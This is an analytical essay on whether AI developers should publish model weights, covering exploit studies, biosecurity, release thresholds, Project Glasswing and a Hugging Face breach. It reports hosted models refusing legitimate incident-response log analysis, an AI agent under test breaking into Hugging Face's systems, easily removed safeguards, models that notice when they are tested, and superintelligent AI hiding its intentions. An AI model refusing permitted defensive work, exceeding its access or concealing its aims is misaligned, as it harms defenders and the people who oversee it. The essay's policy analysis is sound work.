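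In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) played an unsophisticated attacker using GLM-5.3. For each Firefox version, they gave the model at most 48 hours and only information that was public on the day of release. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Visiting a web page would have been enough to expose the files on a user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

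The researchers spent more than $100,000 in all, partly on building a realistic test environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of that preparation, so a first attack would cost more than $1,000, though the sixth would not. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27.

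Anthropic had already found this capability in Mythos Preview, which could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. But few people had access to Mythos Preview, while anyone could use GLM-5.3.

Ament and colleagues paid for hosted access instead of running the weights themselves, and no host, including Z.ai, refused or stopped them. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Hosting therefore prevents harm only if the host works to prevent misuse. A developer that barely monitors its service cannot cite safety as its reason for keeping its weights private.

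The study also supports defences other than closure. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which may still be too slow against an attack that takes 12 hours to build. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and nobody else has settled the question. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that they help attackers more, at least in the short term.

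### Biological weapons

A browser maker can correct a flaw in days, but biological defence is far slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccines arrived in record time that December. Much of the world waited another year or more for doses. Other defences, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, require new laws in many countries. Defenders can't catch up in the months after a model's release, so the same increase in an attacker's abilities justifies more caution in biology than in hacking.

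However, a model can only provide advice. An attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and a model's score on written questions is weak evidence that it could guide a novice through the work. Researchers can test this by having people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model, but such trials are slow. Developers already find it hard to rule out the danger. Zhang reports that Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently exclude Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

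A developer worried about biological misuse may be able to filter hazardous material out of the training data instead of closing the model. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models that learned the material and then received safety training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Users can still supply the missing information themselves, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because finding and repairing a flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting it.

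### Waiting for the first serious attack

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander opposes putting effort into a ban now, although he expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually. He argues that the public resents any sacrifice to prepare for a disaster but accepts drastic measures as soon as a small one happens. He therefore thinks campaigners should press for early action only against dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

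He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He leaves out hacking because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological terrorism worries him more. He notes that most attackers have been incompetent, with a median of zero deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that would have killed one person might kill two, and governments would then ban the models responsible.

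Alexander grants that this might fail, because biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody might attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase, the chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is *e*^(−0.5), or 61%. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it made them four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to *e*^(−2), or about 14%, which is still high when the possible result is a pandemic. He also replies that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to act. That is plausible, but they might respond with rules about hacking only.

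Özcan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Their argument is stronger because releases can't be undone. A ban after the first attack would stop later releases, but every model already published would remain in circulation, including the one used in the attack. Waiting is therefore safe only if the worst harm those models could enable would be tolerable.

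Alexander's argument is mainly about political campaigning. A company does not use up political capital by withholding its own model, so it can agree with everything he says about bans and still keep a dangerous model private.

### What a ban could reach

His argument also assumes that a ban would work once governments wanted one. American export controls generally do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain. When the US Commerce Department placed controls on the weights of the most powerful models in January 2025, it exempted open weights, and it withdrew the rule that May. The history of encryption software also suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. In the 1990s federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann because his program PGP had spread abroad, but people around the world had copies by the time prosecutors dropped the case without charges in 1996.

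A ban could still restrict much of the publication and use of open models. Legislators could forbid companies in their country to publish new models above some level of capability, order repositories such as Hugging Face to remove existing ones, and forbid businesses to use them. They could not remove copies from private disks or from servers in countries that didn't cooperate. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to publish, so law-abiding American users, including people who defend computer systems, would lose the best open models while criminals kept access to them.

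Regulating the hosts looks more promising. Few attackers can afford the hardware for the largest models, so many will rent access, as Ament and colleagues did. A law could require companies that host powerful open models to monitor for attacks and check who their customers are. It would miss well-funded groups with their own hardware, and it would miss more people over time as consumer hardware becomes able to run more capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year.

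### Thresholds for release

Several proposals would tie the release of weights to what testers find. They differ mainly in what a developer has to show before publishing.

| Proposal | Condition for publishing the weights | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Even after malicious fine-tuning, the model stays below "High" in biology and hacking and does not greatly advance open models in biology | The developer |
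| Özcan and colleagues | Credible evidence that people can effectively mitigate the risks | Developers, with outside evaluators and standard-setters |
| Tse and colleagues | Risk stays broadly acceptable for the model and for altered versions of it | The developer |
| Toh and Jain | The model falls below the top tier on capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record | Preferably an independent body |

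Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Under their framework, developers may publish green models freely, should release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of red ones. The thresholds are lower for open models than for hosted ones, because a host's safeguards absorb some of the risk. They also change with society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable once, say, browser makers ship fixes faster. This is sensible, but it leaves a great deal to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai itself developed, as an example of good practice. Staging gave security partners early access, but Fasano and colleagues still found the published model's safeguards easy to bypass.

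Toh and Jain's rule is stricter and simpler. Each system goes in the highest tier that any of the four criteria indicates, and the public may not download anything in the top tier. They would use training compute, which European law already treats as a sign of risk, only to set a minimum tier. The rule's weakness is that the top tier covers any model at or near the frontier and many that act for long periods without supervision, as many good models now do. The rule would keep many of them private even if they added no danger or an equivalent were already public.

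Any threshold also depends on who carries the burden of proof. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger as saying that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Developers may never publish a very capable model if they must prove it safe, as Özcan and colleagues come close to demanding, but some dangerous models will be released if critics must prove danger. Zhang suggests specifying the attacker, including their skills, money, equipment and time, before running the tests. A developer could then make a testable claim, such as that a lone amateur with $10,000 gains little from the model, without having to claim that nobody could ever misuse it.

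### Two models compared

The safety case for closing a small model that transcribes speech in a minority language fails at the first requirement, because the model adds little danger. The worst plausible use is a government monitoring the people who speak the language, but a government can pay for its own transcription model. Offering the model only through a hosted service would do little to prevent misuse, and a doctor who used it would have to send patients' recordings to another company's servers.

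Whether to withhold a small voice-cloning model is harder to decide, because criminals use cloned voices for fraud. Hosting the model gives more protection than releasing its weights, since a host can add hidden markers to the generated audio that anyone running the weights privately can leave out. But open voice-cloning models already exist, so withholding another prevents little harm unless it is much more convincing or needs a much shorter recording of the victim.

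Whether withholding a model with expert hacking ability prevents harm depends on when it is withheld. In April 2026, no open model could do what Mythos Preview did, and Anthropic had a strong safety case for withholding it. That case has been much weaker since August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. A developer with a clearly better model can still make that case, but not for long. When AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, tested GLM-5.2, it found that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months.

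## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Open models have recently caught up with closed ones in hacking within months, so withholding a dangerous model mostly delays access to its capabilities, and the delay is longer for some than for others. An intelligence agency may steal the weights, train its own model or buy access through a middleman. A hospital's two-person IT team will probably wait until somebody publishes a model it can use. If the agency gets access first, withholding the model has given attackers a head start over defenders.

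In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) turned this worry into a mathematical model of the benefits and drawbacks of release. Most of the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey starts with a developer that already has a model useful to both attackers and defenders. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't do this and use whatever is easy to get, so there are more of them once a model is public. The defenders are a large, scattered group of software maintainers and security teams.

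The developer can host the model and control who uses it. It can give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later, which Commey calls a defender-first window. Or it can publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards that a skilled user could remove or with hardly any.

Nobody knows in advance how long a group will take to find a substitute, so Commey treats the wait as random. Each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, and waits 1/λ years on average. A group's overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route it could take. For example, if an agency would steal a model at a rate of 0.5 a year and get an equivalent foreign one at a rate of 0.45, its overall rate is 0.95. Commey uses an overall rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Both rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, and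 nobody has measured either.

### What release adds to each group

With a constant rate, the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If the developer publishes on the first day, everyone has the model, but this makes a difference only to people who would otherwise still be waiting. Release therefore adds *q*·*e*^(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With *q* = 1 for everyone, the formula gives these results:

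| Group | Assumed rate per year | Added after 3 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

After a year, release has helped defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because more of the defenders would still have been waiting without it. But the difference is only 0.11, and at these rates it never grows noticeably. It also disappears if the model is about 28% more useful for attack than for defence.

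The harm opportunists do can easily outweigh the net gain from release. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated attackers' hands. Release then produces a net gain of 0.11, excluding opportunists. Opportunists gain nearly 1 unit of capability, so release is a mistake if a unit does even an eighth as much harm in their hands as in sophisticated attackers' hands. Without any opportunists, a permanent loss worth more than 0.11 from weights that nobody can recall would also make release a mistake.

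Defenders may also find substitutes faster than attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and release adds 0.82 to the attackers but only 0.22 to the defenders. Defenders could easily be faster where developers check their customers, because criminal gangs have to get around a check that honest companies can pass.

Commey treats the two groups' waits as independent, but in hacking, attackers and defenders could download the most important recent substitute, GLM-5.3, on the same day. If most substitutes arrive through public releases, the two rates are nearly equal and the attackers' advantage mostly disappears. Attackers keep whatever they gain from routes that defenders can't lawfully use, such as theft.

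### When publishing beats hosting

Commey also calculates how quickly sophisticated attackers must find substitutes before it is better to publish a model than to host it. The calculation discounts later harm and benefit at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year.

Suppose these attackers would do $10 billion of damage, after discounting, if they had the model from the first day. If they have to find a substitute first, they still do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of that damage, which is 73% at a rate of 0.95. Hosting therefore prevents only $2.7 billion of damage. If the other effects of publishing (gains to defenders and ordinary users, minus any misuse by opportunists) are worth $4 billion more than those of hosting, publishing is the better choice.

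The two policies are equally good when hosting prevents $4 billion of damage, which means that attackers do 60% of the damage anyway. If θ is that share, the threshold rate at which attackers find a substitute is ρθ/(1 − θ), or 0.35 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.525 a year, which is an average wait of 1.9 years. Publishing is better if attackers take less time than that on average, and hosting is better if they take longer.

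Extra damage by opportunists quickly weakens the case for publishing. If they would do $3 billion more damage with published weights, the other effects of publishing are worth only $1 billion. θ rises to 0.9 and the threshold to 3.15 a year, so publishing is better only if sophisticated attackers need less than four months on average to get an equivalent model. If opportunists would do more than $4 billion of extra damage, there is no threshold, and hosting is better even if every intelligence agency already has an equivalent model.

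A developer may have good reason to keep a model from people who couldn't get anything like it on their own, even if withholding it does nothing to stop the Chinese government and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The common argument that "the Chinese government will get it anyway" is therefore incomplete.

### What the simulations depend on

In the full comparison of four policies, Commey assumes that harm grows disproportionately as attackers pull ahead of defenders. The computer can set the defender-first window to any length up to two years. Commey runs the comparison first with baseline assumptions, then with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

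| Policy | Welfare at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosting with controls | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best window at the baseline was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation because it is so close to the two-year limit.

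The shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities either. Hosting did best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. Its share also rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest.

Two of Commey's assumptions seem to favour open weights too much. The baseline gives open weights with safeguards more than four times the yearly general benefits of hosting. That may be fair if only a few approved organisations can use the hosted model, but it seems much too high if anyone can buy access. Commey varied the size of this advantage but never gave hosting the larger benefits.

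The baseline also assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, which looks high given that opportunists can download copies that others have already altered. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* repeats one company's figure of 22 million downloads in 30 days in a discussion of models on Hugging Face with no safety layer. Many people have harmless reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, but unrestricted copies are evidently not hard to find. If the safeguards deter very little, publishing a model with them is much closer to publishing it without them, which was the policy that did best least often.

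### A head start for defenders

Giving selected defenders early access to a model works only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Besides having the model, someone has to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them.

Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish this work and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that they finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is μ*e*^(−μ*t*)d*t*, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is *e*^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

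μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

This is Commey's fifth proposition. With μ = 2, λ = 0.95 and a window of half a year, the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.77, so the window works about 52% of the time. Commey's own baseline μ is 2.5, which raises the chance to about 60%.

Faster deployment helps more than a longer window. In the example, extending the window to a full year raises the chance that defenders deploy in time from 52% to 64%. An endless window raises it only to 68%, because attackers will sometimes find a substitute first. Doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 74% with the original window. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and quick attackers (λ = 4), even an endless window would work only one time in nine.

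### Project Glasswing

Anthropic attempted such a head start by restricting Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), in April 2026 the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

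Unlike the developer in Commey's model, Anthropic didn't plan to publish the weights eventually, so the window would last until another developer caught up. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in two of Anthropic's tests. The window had lasted about four months against attackers who rely on public models.

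Defenders used the time to find flaws. Anthropic reported in its first progress update, in May, that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Fixing them was much slower in open-source software, where the maintainers are often volunteers. By the time of that update, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. After nearly five months, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked the published records and found that fewer than 10% of 26,153 possible flaws had reached a maintainer (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 as patched,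 while its more detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about one in eight.

These figures are hard to turn into a value for μ. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If patching were the only step, μ would be about 26 a year, and a four-month window would work 96% of the time against attackers with a λ of 0.95. But if we count from finding a possible flaw to patching it, 421 of 26,153 patched in nearly five months implies a μ of about 0.04 and a success rate of about 1%. Both values are misleading. The higher one leaves out the time needed to check a flaw before patching it and to get users to install the fix afterwards. The lower one counts many flaws that are minor or not worth fixing. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model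 and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. An unpatched flaw also does no harm unless an attacker finds it too.

Companies that control their own software probably benefited much more from the window. Anthropic reported that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

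The programme's coverage was also limited. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic admitted about 150 more in June, but said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The number of organisations understates the programme's reach, though, because one fix at Apple or Microsoft protects an enormous number of people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

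In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the partners received anything special. He denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures it won't explain. Mozilla's experience is evidence against his claim about the model's ability, although Mozilla was comparing different versions of Firefox.

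If Schneier is right, the window helped the selected defenders less and hurt the excluded ones less. Anthropic accepts that public models could already find many flaws, but they were worse than Mythos Preview at finding the subtlest ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. That difference would make Mythos Preview more useful to attackers than to defenders, which is a good reason to withhold it. However, the window closed before most of the open-source fixes were ready.

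Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a newer policy that isn't among Commey's four. Since August, companies have been able to scan their code with the stronger Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't give the model instructions. This could reach many more defenders while giving opportunists very little, but it helps only with tasks that the tool's designers anticipated.

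### Hugging Face and the models that refused

In July 2026, after an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's staff urgently needed to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first gave the log to leading hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) later reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

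The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attack records nor the credentials in them left the company.

Advocates of openness emphasized this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in an interview, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His company's business depends on open models, but his point is fair, because a tool that may refuse is much less useful during an attack than one that won't.

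The incident is better evidence against clumsy safeguards than against private weights. Anthropic hadn't withheld Opus or Fable from Hugging Face, and reading a log doesn't require a model that can hack into systems. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Commey adds that nobody has run the same investigation on both kinds of model, so we don't know how long the refusals delayed the work or how much difference GLM-5.2 made.

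Hugging Face's experience shows that an open model can shorten a defender's wait to almost nothing if the defender has the right equipment. Hugging Face had powerful computers and people who knew how to use them, but a small hospital has neither. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3.

### Would verified access have been enough?

Developers could instead check who their customers are and relax the safeguards for genuine defenders. Anthropic already had such a scheme in July. According to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approved security professionals met fewer refusals on Opus and Sonnet, but the scheme didn't cover Fable. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, required customers to let it retain their data, and warned that it might still block legitimate work.

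OpenAI had a scheme too, and OpenAI listed malware analysis among its intended uses. OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face only after the incident.

Applying during the attack would have helped little. Two business days is a long wait when an intruder may still be in the system, and Hugging Face needed only hours once it had a model that would do the work. If it had been approved beforehand, it could probably have done much of the work on a hosted model, though it would have needed a fallback in case the model refused to process part of the log.

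Anthropic's current scheme fits the need better. Since October, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered a level of access that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers as well as organisations can apply. Anthropic still aims to decide on applications within two days, and still warns of mistaken refusals.

Confidentiality is harder to solve. Most approved customers must let Anthropic retain data, so a company investigating a break-in would hand its attack records to an outsider just after discovering that some of its secrets had leaked. It can cancel stolen passwords before sending the records, but any medical details about patients would remain sensitive. Anthropic plans to let some organisations keep the data in storage they control.

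A defender also can't be sure that hosted access will last. Forlini reports that in June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An approved customer could lose access this way without having done anything wrong.

Commey suggests two remedies. A developer could offer an emergency mode to responders it has already identified, limited to one incident and with a record of everything they do. Or a defender could keep a tested model on its own computers, and the developer needn't release that model to the public. GLM-5.2 already fills that role for investigating break-ins. A model with new attacking abilities would be riskier to hand out. If its developer gave private copies to thousands of hospitals and power companies, one copy would probably leak, and the opportunists would then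 have the model too.

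## What other reasons are given for closing models, and how can a stated reason be tested?

A developer may have reasons for closing a model besides profit and the risk of misuse. The model may contain private data, publishing it may help a hostile government, or a careful developer may need to stay ahead of its rivals while it works on safety. Each of these can be a good reason, but each is also convenient for a company that sells closed access. Although outsiders can't know the executives' motives, they can compare the stated reason with what the company restricts, for how long and for whom.

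### Private data in the weights

Models memorise parts of their training data. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, some of which contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' records, anyone who has the weights can search for such passages indefinitely. A host can limit the number of questions, block suspicious ones, and retrain the model if a patient withdraws consent, but it can't retrain copies that other people have downloaded.

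Hosting is far from perfect protection, though. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, partly by asking it to repeat one word forever. OpenAI could block this method after learning about it, but removing personal details before training would have protected people whether or not the weights were public.

Closure does even less for people who never agreed to the use of their work. A company that copies a novel without permission does so before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* mentions that Anthropic, which has kept all its models closed, settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The writers wouldn't necessarily have learned much from published weights either. *Recital 104* of the EU's AI Act gives this as a reason why even open-source developers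 must summarise their training data and have a copyright compliance policy.

The privacy argument is therefore strong for a model trained on confidential records that people supplied for a limited purpose, but much weaker for a general model trained mostly on public web pages.

### National security

Dario Amodei set out the main national security worry in Anthropic's reply to the July 2026 open letter on open weights. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. He thinks China cannot do this without American chips. If he is right, publishing the weights of a leading American model would give the Chinese government a model trained with computing power that export controls deny it, although it would still need chips to run the model.

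That is a reason for American developers to keep their best weights private, but it isn't a reason to ban Chinese open models, and Amodei doesn't use it as one. He thinks this threat doesn't depend on whether Chinese developers publish their weights, because the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the army.

Closure may deny a rival government less than it seems to, because most closed developers sell access. Amodei himself writes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Closure can also reduce a country's influence. Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, argues that restrictions on open models would lead programmers to build on foreign ones, much as earlier programmers built the internet on Linux. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has already used American restrictions in its marketing. According to The Next Web, it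 launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline in June and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%.

These objections are most persuasive for models that Chinese companies can already match. Withholding such a model denies China almost nothing and leaves foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. If a model is clearly ahead, delaying China's access by even a few months could matter militarily.

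### Time for safety work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest account of the third reason in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and research ideas promptly. He expected this to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, because existing methods would spread faster and at little cost, even though developers might invest less without monopoly income.

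He was concerned with the end of a race to build superintelligent AI, and asked how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of the system works. It can stop to do this if it is nine months ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, stopping would put it behind a rival that may be less careful. A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance. In Bostrom's example, a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

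A larger field is also more likely to include somebody reckless. If each competitor independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for *n* competitors, which is 19% with two and 65% with ten.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. It would make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. Developers would have less reason to cut corners if they expected to share in the benefits even after losing the race. Outsiders could also help with safety, where he thinks developers deceive themselves more easily than about performance because they get less objective feedback. Faster progress is another benefit if we care mainly about people alive today, since more of them would live to gain from it.

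His conclusions are tentative. He considers the loss of the option to slow down an important drawback of openness about science and code when the goal is to avoid human extinction and comparable disasters. But he thinks developers should share safety techniques, and generally also their goals and how they govern themselves. A company that cites this argument should therefore publish its safety research even if it publishes nothing else.

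One of Bostrom's models bears on premise 3, that large firms lead whether or not they close. It assumes that an AI requires several key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a constant rate. If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a particular idea during the project, a team of ten has a 63% chance, 6.6 times as high. If each group works in secret and needs three ideas, the team is about 290 (6.6³) times as likely to find them all. If everyone publishes and the winner only has to add the last idea, the team's advantage is roughly ten to one. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power. Still, it suggests that secrecy can greatly increase a large research team's advantage.

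This is a better reason to keep new methods secret than to keep every model closed. Finished weights don't help much in building a successor, so a developer could publish a model well behind its best one without losing much of its lead.

A lead also improves safety only if the developer uses it for safety work, and closure may not produce a comfortable lead at all. The largest American laboratories keep their best models closed and still race one another. On July 28, 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for the United States to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's, and attributes the appeal partly to intense competitive pressure. The appeal suggests that the signatories doubted their companies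 could safely slow down on their own.

Finally, the argument works only for a developer that is more careful than its rivals. Bostrom warns in a note that most groups will probably think they are unusually altruistic and concerned with safety, whether or not they are, so the argument can easily become a rationalisation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why people with moral motives and people with commercial ones so often support the same rule. Some American states made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they shut down legal competitors for the day.

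In his 1999 follow-up, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that the sellers care about a rule's details. Bootleggers would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted less competition, not less drinking. His best example is a 1977 American clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power plant, even one burning clean coal, to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of dirty coal, who would have lost customers if plants could have met an emissions limit by switching to cleaner coal.

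A rule that forbids open weights resembles the scrubber requirement, because it prescribes how developers supply models. A rule that forbids releasing models with a specified dangerous capability is closer to a limit on emissions, because a developer can comply by making an open model without that capability.

A single AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Its researchers may sincerely fear what they are building, while its sales staff benefit from fewer competitors. The company can close its own model without persuading legislators, but a moral reason helps it keep the goodwill of customers and staff.

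A restriction can still be justified when a company profits from it. In the early 1990s American courts and regulators stopped logging on more than five million acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its first-quarter earnings rose 81%. We can't tell from these profits whether the owls needed the forest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which describes how technology companies shape the rules that govern them, also grants that this influence doesn't always make regulation futile or malign.

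However, we should rely less on a company's word when it has a financial motive. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a company that profits from closure announces that it is. If the company would say this 95% of the time about a dangerous model and 60% of the time about a harmless one, the announcement raises the chance only to 28%. If the company would instead lose money by closing the model, and so would say this about a harmless model only 5% of the time, the announcement would raise the chance to 83%. Once an independent laboratory has repeated the tests and found the danger, the company's motive hardly matters.

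### Five tests of a stated reason

Yandle lists some signs that sellers have influenced a rule, such as stricter limits for newcomers and exemptions for existing producers. With a few additions, they suggest five questions to ask about any restriction on AI models:

1. **Does it cover only the dangerous capability?** Fear of hacking is no reason to withhold a translation model that can't hack.
2. **Does it end when the danger does?** It should also end when people who would misuse the model can get a good substitute elsewhere.
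3. **Does it bind its author?** A company that asks for a rule should have to obey it too, at some real cost.
4. **Can outsiders check the evidence?** They need enough access to find out that the developer is mistaken.
5. **Who gets access?** The choice should follow from the stated reason. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic said it wanted to protect critical software and gave early access to organisations that maintain it.

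A carelessly drafted restriction can do badly on these tests even when the danger is real. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows that an unnecessary restriction can also do well on them.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It instead released a version less than a tenth of the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this an experiment, admitted that it might be the wrong decision, and promised to discuss the policy again in six months.

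OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Before that final release, it gave outside researchers access to the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the full model's small increase over the August version as a reason to publish it, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

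OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 does well on most of the tests. OpenAI set a date for reviewing the restriction, lifted it within nine months, and chose outside partners who studied disinformation, extremism, bias and the detection of machine-written text. It wasn't selling access to the model, so it gained little from delaying publication except publicity. The restriction's scope was less well chosen, because OpenAI also withheld the training code and data and did not release them with the final model.

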